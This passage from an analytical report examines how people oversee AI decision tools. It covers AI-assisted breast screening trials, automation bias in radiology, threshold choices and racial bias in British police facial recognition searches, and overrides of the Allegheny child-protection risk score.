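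The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is good evidence that AI with fewer readings was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). The next screening would probably have found some of the rest, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Both kinds raise sensitivity, so the increase doesn't prove that women benefited. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most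 likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### What the Swedish radiologists added

Transpara flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the interim analysis they recalled only 189 of 490 (39%). Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have added 301 women and increased the AI group's recalls by about a third. A few of those 301 may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the low false-alarm rate clearly depended on radiologists overriding the software.

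Lång and colleagues deliberately let the score influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This makes sense under the cost rule, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a woman from a high-risk group. But if the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the only radiologist who reads the examination has been told that cancer is unlikely.

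### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM was much larger but provides weaker evidence about cause and effect. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose for each examination whether to use AI software from Vara. Some Vara employees worked on the study. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

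This choice created a serious bias. Some radiologists used the AI software for the examinations it had labelled "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for studying suspicious images. Cancers therefore tended to fall into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group.

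After the correction, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, a statistically significant increase of 17.6%. The recall rate did not differ significantly, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The recall result depends heavily on the correction, because the uncorrected rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. A test with a fake intervention found almost no remaining bias in the detection result, but its margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way. The Swedish trial's similar result makes the German one more credible.

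### The "normal" label and the safety net

Vara's software uses two thresholds. It labels examinations with very low scores "normal", and 59% of the AI group received this label. The highest-scoring 1.5% trigger an alert called the safety net, which appears only after the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it. The software gives no label or alert for examinations between the two thresholds.

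| How the cancer came to light (AI group) | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist was suspicious despite a "normal" label | 1,905 | 20 |
| A radiologist saw nothing suspicious, then accepted a safety-net alert | 541 | 204 |
| Other readings | 9,157 | 1,455 |

The safety net led to the detection of ten times as many cancers as radiologists found among the examinations the software labelled "normal". Radiologists found most of the cancers without needing the alert, and the company set the threshold for "normal" so low that few cancers were left to find in that group. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the software was ten times as good as the radiologists.

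Eisemann and colleagues write that readers would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be a slight overstatement, because in 59% of the AI group only one of the two readers used the software, and the other might have noticed some of these cancers anyway. But 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the corrected difference of 1.0 per 1,000.

### Why the order matters

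A radiologist who sees the AI's opinion first may search less carefully where it has marked nothing. With the safety net, the radiologist has to search the whole image and commit to a verdict before learning whether the AI disagrees, so a missing alert can't falsely reassure them during the search. Radiologists who rely on the safety net might still become less careful over time.

The order also keeps the number of alerts down. Radiologists had already flagged 1,726 of the 3,959 examinations that triggered the safety net, so the software showed no alert for those. It showed an alert in only one examination in 117, and about one in 11 of these alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. In the Michigan test, Epic's original sepsis model was correct for a similar share of the hospitalisations it flagged (12%), but it flagged nearly one hospitalisation in five, which would give staff far more to check.

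Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of these rejections were right, but Eisemann and colleagues planned to check the women's later diagnoses. Because the software recorded the radiologist's verdict before showing the alert, researchers can at least separate what the radiologist noticed from what the alert added.

Radiologists see the "normal" label before they read the examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the label and 30 seconds on those without a label or alert. In the AI group, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations labelled "normal". In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI, they found 0.23 per 1,000 examinations that the software had also classed as normal. This difference may not be an effect of the label, because the numbers are small (20 cancers and 25) and the radiologists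 chose which examinations to read with AI. But it is what one would expect if the label made them look less carefully.

Radiologists who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's output can still defer to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence in* (2026) describes trainee radiologists who saw an AI's output after their own reading. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI's output showed something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

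### When the AI is deliberately wrong

The mammogram experiment mentioned in the first section shows how badly people can judge images when they see the AI's verdict alongside them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. They told the radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but they had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

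| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by advice that overstated how suspicious a finding was.

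Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy artery, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

### Why the experiment and the trials differ

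In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists performed very poorly when they were given wrong advice. In Sweden and Germany, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it. These results are compatible because the Swedish and German studies measured the average effect of an AI that was usually right, while the experiment measured what happens when the AI is wrong.

A reader's overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. The advice was wrong for 30% of the 40 test mammograms, and at that rate an inexperienced reader with the accuracies in the table would be right about 62% of the time. If the advice were wrong only 3% of the time, the same reader would be right about 78% of the time, less than two points below the score with perfect advice. This assumes that the reader trusts both systems equally, but people may well check a more reliable system less.

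In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the experiment's readings didn't affect any patient. The outcomes also differed, because Dratsch and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it was in the right category. Rating a "benign" mammogram "probably benign" was therefore an error. Screening radiologists mainly have to decide whether to recall a woman, and many one-step errors wouldn't change that decision.

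The form of the advice probably also matters. Radiologists in the experiment received a complete verdict on each mammogram, while those in MASAI and PRAIM received a risk level or a marked area, and could check the mark by looking at that part of the image. They could also refer difficult cases to colleagues.

A smaller eye-tracking study suggests that wrong marks are less dangerous than missing ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 difficult cases without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. When the AI had marked something harmless, they cleared 39% of these healthy women, up from 21% without AI. When it had failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images slightly less. Readers can examine and reject a false mark, but when the AI misses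 a cancer, they have to find it without a prompt.

Some Swedish and German radiologists probably missed cancers for this reason. The trials would not reveal these misses as long as the AI helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to overlook. An average benefit justifies using the system, but it is still worth looking for ways to reduce these errors.

According to RSNA, a radiologists' society, Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability alone is unlikely to be enough. The eye-tracking researchers would rather have developers choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers, even if that adds some false marks. They would not want the number of marks to rise greatly, because more marks slowed the readers down.

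### Clearing low-risk examinations without a radiologist

Screening programmes could stop having radiologists read tens of thousands of examinations if AI can identify those with hardly any cancers. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast*, tested this in Córdoba, Spain, by comparing two strategies on the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

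The AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the French cancer site cancer.fr. But recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the others.

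The Spanish trial both left low-risk examinations unread and gave radiologists AI support on the rest. Leaving examinations unread can't find cancers, so the higher detection must have come from the AI support. Comparing AI support with and without reading the low-risk examinations would better show whether radiologists should read them.

Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". Compared with standard double reading, detection would have been 16.7% higher instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Leaving these examinations unread would have missed 20 of the cancers detected in the AI group and avoided 1,885 false alarms. Reading time aside, human review of these examinations is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

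Many people would accept that ratio, but the readings take a lot of time. The average reading took 39 seconds for a "normal" examination and 67 seconds for any other. If both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours for each cancer they found among the "normal" examinations, compared with less than two and a half hours among the rest. A programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using that time differently, such as to screen more women.

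There are still good arguments for keeping a human reader. Some women report a lump, and a program that analyses only images does not take this into account. In MASAI's interim analysis, such symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores below 10. A screening programme that automated these readings would need another way to respond to symptoms. Lång and colleagues also point out that leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established legal requirements, whereas the legal position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain.

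The software could also get worse without anyone noticing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on past British mammograms, where its sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first human reader, counting cancers that appeared over 39 months. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its inputs had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. In an automated programme, the wrong threshold could clear women whose mammograms a human reader should have checked.

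Checking a sample of the cleared examinations would be a slow way to discover that the software had started to miss more cancers. At MASAI's rate for scores of 1 to 7, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two cancers that a radiologist could detect, or about four if the software missed twice as many. A sudden change in the share of examinations that the software clears would be much quicker to spot, and cancer registries would eventually show any rise in interval cancers.

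Newer software won't remove the problem of interval cancers either. A Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of*, found that a later version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Having radiologists read the mammograms without the top score isn't a strong safeguard, since radiologists had missed these cancers too, and some may not have been visible.

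This evidence fairly strongly supports clearing the lowest-risk examinations automatically where radiologists are scarce, provided that somebody monitors the threshold. Where there are enough radiologists, having one read each low-risk examination, as in MASAI, is a reasonable compromise.

### Loss of skill

All of these arrangements depend on radiologists who can recognise cancer without help, and working with AI might erode that ability. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, but in only 22.4% in the three months after.

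The drop was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients or the workload might have changed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez searched four databases and found no other direct study. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, using AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of skill would do most harm when the software fails or isn't available.

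Nobody has shown the same effect in breast screening. MASAI's detection advantage grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect radiologists learning to work with the AI. The increase does not measure how well those radiologists would now read without it. Trainees may be more vulnerable than the experienced doctors in Poland, because they could come to rely on the software before learning to read well without it.

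Screening programmes could check whether radiologists are losing skill by having them read some examinations without AI at regular intervals and tracking the results. The safety net makes radiologists commit to a judgement before it shows them an alert, which might help preserve their skill. But the "normal" label gives them less reason to practise on most examinations.

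## Police facial recognition searches in Britain

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can search a national database for people who look similar. The software doesn't decide whom to arrest, and the government says that officers' checks protect people from the software's mistakes. At low thresholds, these mistakes are far more common for some ethnic groups than for others, so the quality of the checks matters a lot.

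### How a search works

An officer starts with a probe image, usually a still from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. Software from the German company Cognitec compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they have arrested. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a candidate list of the closest faces. Police can shorten the list by setting a threshold score, limiting the number of faces, or both.

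According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on this software, a trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it along with the other evidence in the case. Police must treat the match as a lead and look for other evidence to support it before they act.

British police have been able to run facial recognition searches for more than a decade, but they ran many more after an upgrade in 2021. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports nearly 20,000 searches in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022. Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation, Liberty, has taken part in a court case against police facial recognition. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026), an article on the police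 inspectorate's findings by a company that sells face-comparison software.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches for 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, in a collection of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The photographs were divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men.

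In 3,513 searches, the collection also included a photograph of the volunteer. These searches measured sensitivity, the share that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the collection had no photograph of the volunteer, so any face the software returned was wrong. These measured the false-alarm rate, the share that returned at least one wrong person.

Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But the software needs a threshold to be able to return nobody. Without one, it returns somebody even when the suspect isn't in the database, and officers can't tell from the list alone that everyone on it is innocent.

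| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Each step down in the table's threshold adds more false alarms for each extra suspect found than the step before. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raises sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 2.5. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 raises sensitivity by 0.3 points and the false-alarm rate by 19.5. If the suspect were in the database in half of all searches, that last step would add about 65 searches that return wrong faces for every extra suspect found.

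Real searches are harder than the test, in which the volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The right person can score much lower when the search uses a poor CCTV image, so a threshold of 0.90 may miss far more than 8% of suspects.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, which gives every suspect more lookalikes. If each additional 180,000 photographs added the same independent chance of a false alarm, a rate of 0.2% would grow to about 19%, and 2.7% to about 94%. These estimates are probably too high, because some faces have many lookalikes and others few, and because blurred images may also reduce the scores of wrong candidates. Even so, the laboratory percentages can't be taken as the error rates in police use.

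### Unequal errors at one threshold

At a threshold of 0.80, almost one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else, compared with about one in 2,500 for White volunteers. These errors put the people wrongly suggested by the software at risk, not the unknown person in the probe image. Most of those wrongly suggested belong to the same group as the person in the image.

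A single threshold has such different effects because the same score is stronger evidence of a match for some groups than for others. Photographs of two different Black women are more likely to score above 0.80 than photographs of two different White men. A score of 0.82 is therefore strong evidence that two pictures show the same White man, but much weaker evidence that they show the same Black woman. An officer who finds that score equally convincing in both cases will make more mistakes about Black women.

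Lowering the threshold also affects groups differently. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 raised sensitivity for White volunteers by 1.8 points, with hardly any false alarms. For Black women, it raised sensitivity by 1.4 points and the false-alarm rate by 8.7 points. Police could in principle use a separate threshold for each group, but they would have to classify people by race and sex before searching, which many people would object to. Better software would avoid the need to classify people this way.

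At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false alarms but still performed unequally across ethnic groups, finding 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The best compromise in these tests was 0.85, where the differences in false alarms between groups were not statistically significant. With only 401 volunteers, though, the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

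The laboratory also calculated who would appear at the top of the list when every candidate is wrong. It assumed a threshold of 0.70 and searches that followed the pattern of arrests around 2021. Black women would make up 9% of these wrong top candidates, although they were about 1% of the people arrested. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69%.

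This calculation used the evenly balanced test collection. The real database comes from arrests and probably contains far more White men, which would give White suspects many more lookalikes than they had in the test, so the real imbalance could be smaller. Somebody would have to run the test on the real database to find out.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes what followed, based on internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

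The forces said they were getting fewer leads, and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". They also argued that the bias posed little risk because people would make the final decision about any arrest. This argument reasonably applies the cost rule from the first section. A miss can leave a violent offender free. If an operator reliably rejects the wrong faces, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to deal with, so the threshold should be low.

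Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and added that wrong matches also waste police time. The forces' argument also leaves out the fact that, while victims of every background may benefit from the extra leads, innocent Black and Asian people in the database bear a disproportionate share of the risk.

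The secrecy made the decision harder to defend. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing to have heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office and the NPCC wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office has said that at the police's operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of tests where there was a match to find. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups become large.

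### Why the fall in matches doesn't settle the argument

A "potential match" means only that the software returned a face, which may be the wrong one. The fall from 56% to 14% therefore does not necessarily mean that three-quarters of the useful results were lost.

If the higher threshold worked as well as 0.90 did in the laboratory, it would find 92% of suspects who were in the database and return no wrong faces. If 14% of searches then returned someone, the suspect must have been in the database in about 15% of searches. Lowering the threshold could therefore find the suspect in only about one more search in 100. The other 41 percentage points of the fall would be searches that had returned only innocent people.

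The probe images may instead have been so poor that the higher threshold found only a quarter of the suspects who were in the database. The same 14% would then mean that the suspect was in the database in 56% of searches, and every lost match could have been correct. The published figures are equally consistent with both scenarios.

Evidence from Scotland points towards the first. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead. If searches elsewhere in Britain were about as productive, most of the potential matches in the 56% must have produced no lead. But Scottish officers may use the database differently, so this is only weak evidence.

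Police could answer the question with cases they have already solved. They would search the database with the original CCTV images at both thresholds and count how often the search at each threshold returned the person identified by other evidence. They should include cases they solved without facial recognition, since otherwise the sample would contain only suspects whom the software had found. The NPCC could have done this before deciding which threshold to keep.

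### Whether officers reject the wrong faces

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that police take no further action "without trained officers carefully reviewing results". Researchers at the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software and treated the question of whether operators correct the bias as outside the scope of their evaluation.

Experiments elsewhere give reason to worry about how well people review facial recognition matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Students looking for an adult's face made errors more than half the time, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, beat both groups by 20 percentage points but still made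 many mistakes.

The results cast doubt on the assumption that doing the job every day makes people good at it, although the participants were not police officers, and an investigator usually knows more about a case than two photographs can show. Both the passport officers and the specialists could be described as "trained", but there was a large difference in how well they performed.

Checking a candidate list is hard because the software has already removed the faces that are easy to reject and left those that resemble the suspect. An operator's judgement that one of them looks like the suspect adds much less evidence than it seems to, because the software selected it for the same reason. In a database of 19 million photographs, several people may look like a blurred figure on CCTV.

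Even good operators wouldn't remove the inequality. Suppose they reject 90% of wrong candidates, whatever the person's race. At the laboratory's rate for a threshold of 0.80, wrong identifications per 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would fall from 55 to about 5.5 for Black people and from 0.4 to 0.04 for White people. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but a search for a Black person would still be more than 100 times as likely to end in a wrong identification. To narrow that gap, operators would have to be better at rejecting wrong candidates who are Black than those who are White. Psychologists have generally found that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so the gap might widen in a mostly White police force.

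The investigating officer's check may add little to the operator's, because the officer sees the same photographs and already knows the operator's answer. The EU's AI Act, which doesn't bind British police, calls for separate verifications. Forces could measure what each check contributes by planting searches with known answers, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fictional weapons.

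### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the home he shares with his parents in Southampton. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that facial recognition software had matched him with CCTV footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he had never been. Police held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2am.

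Choudhury has a beard and says the man in the footage had no facial hair, looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin and a bigger nose. Both men are South Asian with curly hair. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers took him into custody. He says the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect.

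Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. The force said that after the software returned a match, the investigating officers made their own visual assessment and decided that he was the man on CCTV.

This explanation may protect the force legally, but it undermines the case for a low threshold. The forces had argued that officers would catch the software's mistakes, yet by this force's own account, its officers compared the pictures and repeated the mistake. One arrest is not enough to establish how often this happens, and bias in the software may not have caused this error, since the software sometimes returns wrong White faces too.

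The case shows how useful evidence other than the face can be. Suppose ten people in the database look equally like the burglar and one of them is guilty, so each has a 10% chance of being the right man. Suppose also that 80% of burglars live within 20 miles of the crime, compared with 2% of people in the database. The probability of guilt then rises to about 82% for a candidate who lives nearby and falls to about 2% for one who lives 100 miles away. These numbers are invented, but an address is easy to check, and given Choudhury's, officers should have looked for much stronger evidence before they arrested him.

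Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action. A judge ruled in 2012, as Wilding recounts, that police were unlawfully keeping the photographs of people released without charge, but forces went on keeping most of them. Choudhury now has a second custody photograph and fears that it will lead to more arrests.

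In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested after the software ranked him 32nd on a list of suggested matches for a stalking suspect. In laboratory tests with clear photographs, whenever the software found the right person, it ranked them first or second. A match ranked so low deserved a great deal of doubt, and if the list had been shorter, officers would not have seen him on it.

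According to NPCC documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That was weak reassurance, because it depended on forces recognising and reporting their own errors. Some people questioned after a false match may never learn that facial recognition was involved.

### Live facial recognition

Police also use cameras that scan the faces of people in the street and compare them with a watchlist, which may include people wanted by the courts. If the software finds a match, it alerts officers nearby. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some forces use a threshold of 0.6. Scores from different companies' software aren't comparable, so these forces aren't necessarily less strict than those searching the national database at 0.8.

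The Met's live facial recognition system raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. The alerts led to 962 arrests. Only about one passer-by in 1,600 set off a correct alert, but the predictive value was still high because false alarms were much rarer, at about one in 330,000 (0.0003%).

A watchlist is much smaller than a database of 19 million photographs, so a passer-by is less likely to resemble someone on it. The officers also have the person in front of them and can ask for identification, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the face. A false alarm should therefore delay someone for a few minutes rather than put them in a cell overnight.

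In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him for more than 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

The Met's figures also leave out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, so they don't measure sensitivity. They don't establish whether the live system is biased either. In the laboratory's 2023 tests of the Met's software, thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62 produced eight false alarms and no statistically significant difference between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Eight false alarms are too few to rule out a substantial difference, and Fussey has made a similar objection. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible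 problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. The High Court dismissed their claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). It found that the policy's rules on where police may use the cameras and whom they may look for were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

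The judges did not rule on whether facial recognition works well. The claimants hadn't argued that the policy was disproportionate or brought a separate discrimination claim, and the case didn't cover searches of the national database. The ruling therefore doesn't address the situation of someone in Choudhury's position. Big Brother Watch has been raising money for an appeal, according to its page *Facial recognition fight*.

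### The inspection and the replacement software

The Home Office responded to the laboratory's findings partly by asking the police inspectorate to examine these searches. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, and that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a match without checking it sufficiently. Inspectors also found that forces kept photographs they should have deleted and didn't always record their searches. Nobody can calculate how often operators are wrong without records of which matches they accepted and rejected.

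In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to run a search before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The extra searches may solve some crimes that police would otherwise have given up on. But if they use worse images, or look for people with no custody photograph, a larger share of the results will be wrong and operators will have more of them to reject.

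The ICO's audits found similar weaknesses. Forces followed data protection rules less well when searching stored images than in live use, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*. Operators search databases out of public view, without the protesters, journalists and lawsuits that live cameras attract.

Better software could make the choice of threshold much easier. The police database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's program, although the company has reached version 5.9 and says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has instead bought a new algorithm from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that algorithm, it can search accurately at settings with no significant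 difference between groups.

It will still be up to the police to use those settings. The Home Office leaves later changes to them as "a matter of operational policy", which allowed forces to reverse the higher threshold in 2024. If the new software also returns fewer leads at its fairest setting, forces will have the same reason to lower the threshold.

New legislation could limit that freedom. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the government promised legislation and an independent body with powers to monitor police and enforce standards. That body could require forces to publish their threshold, justify any change with evidence about correct matches, and test operators before relying on them to catch the software's errors.

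## Overruling a risk score in child protection and bail

When a technical fault gave child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores, they often still made the decision recommended for the correct score. But in a study of bail decisions in a large American city, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

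State law requires Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate some reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, such as those alleging sexual abuse. For the rest, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, the screener and supervisor have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

The tool summarises county records on everyone named in a report, including their demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, welfare benefits and mental-health treatment. It doesn't use the caller's account of what is happening to the child.

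The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. The other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest of these scores. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example in which the screener sees 15 because an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for another report, while a younger one scores 7 and 11.

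If any child in a report scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the default was to investigate. A screener could recommend against investigating, but only a supervisor could approve that. Staff followed the default for 61% of these reports between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### When the tool showed the wrong score

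Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries had sometimes returned zeros by mistake, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare could appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, which had created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recovered the correct scores by rerunning the model on the records without the fault. They then compared each score with the one the screener had seen, and most were the same or close. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which staff were free to decide.

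The effect was large where the tool had understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Reports that should have carried the flag were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

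Staff were less good at disregarding scores that were too high. They rejected 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, so they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Below the highest scores, inflated scores had little effect on how often staff investigated.

The investigators who visited families did not see the score, and their decisions suggest that the screeners had good reasons for overruling it. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

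None of this shows that anyone noticed a wrong score. A screener who gave equal weight to the score and her own reading of the records would investigate a family with a troubling history more often than its low score suggested, even if she suspected no error. Staff did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58%, although the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

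The recalculated scores may also be flawed. The county updates its records as a case develops, for example when it identifies a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could therefore raise the recalculated score and make the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates had little effect. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the rate for reports that wrongly showed a low score should have stayed closer to 58%, and it didn't.

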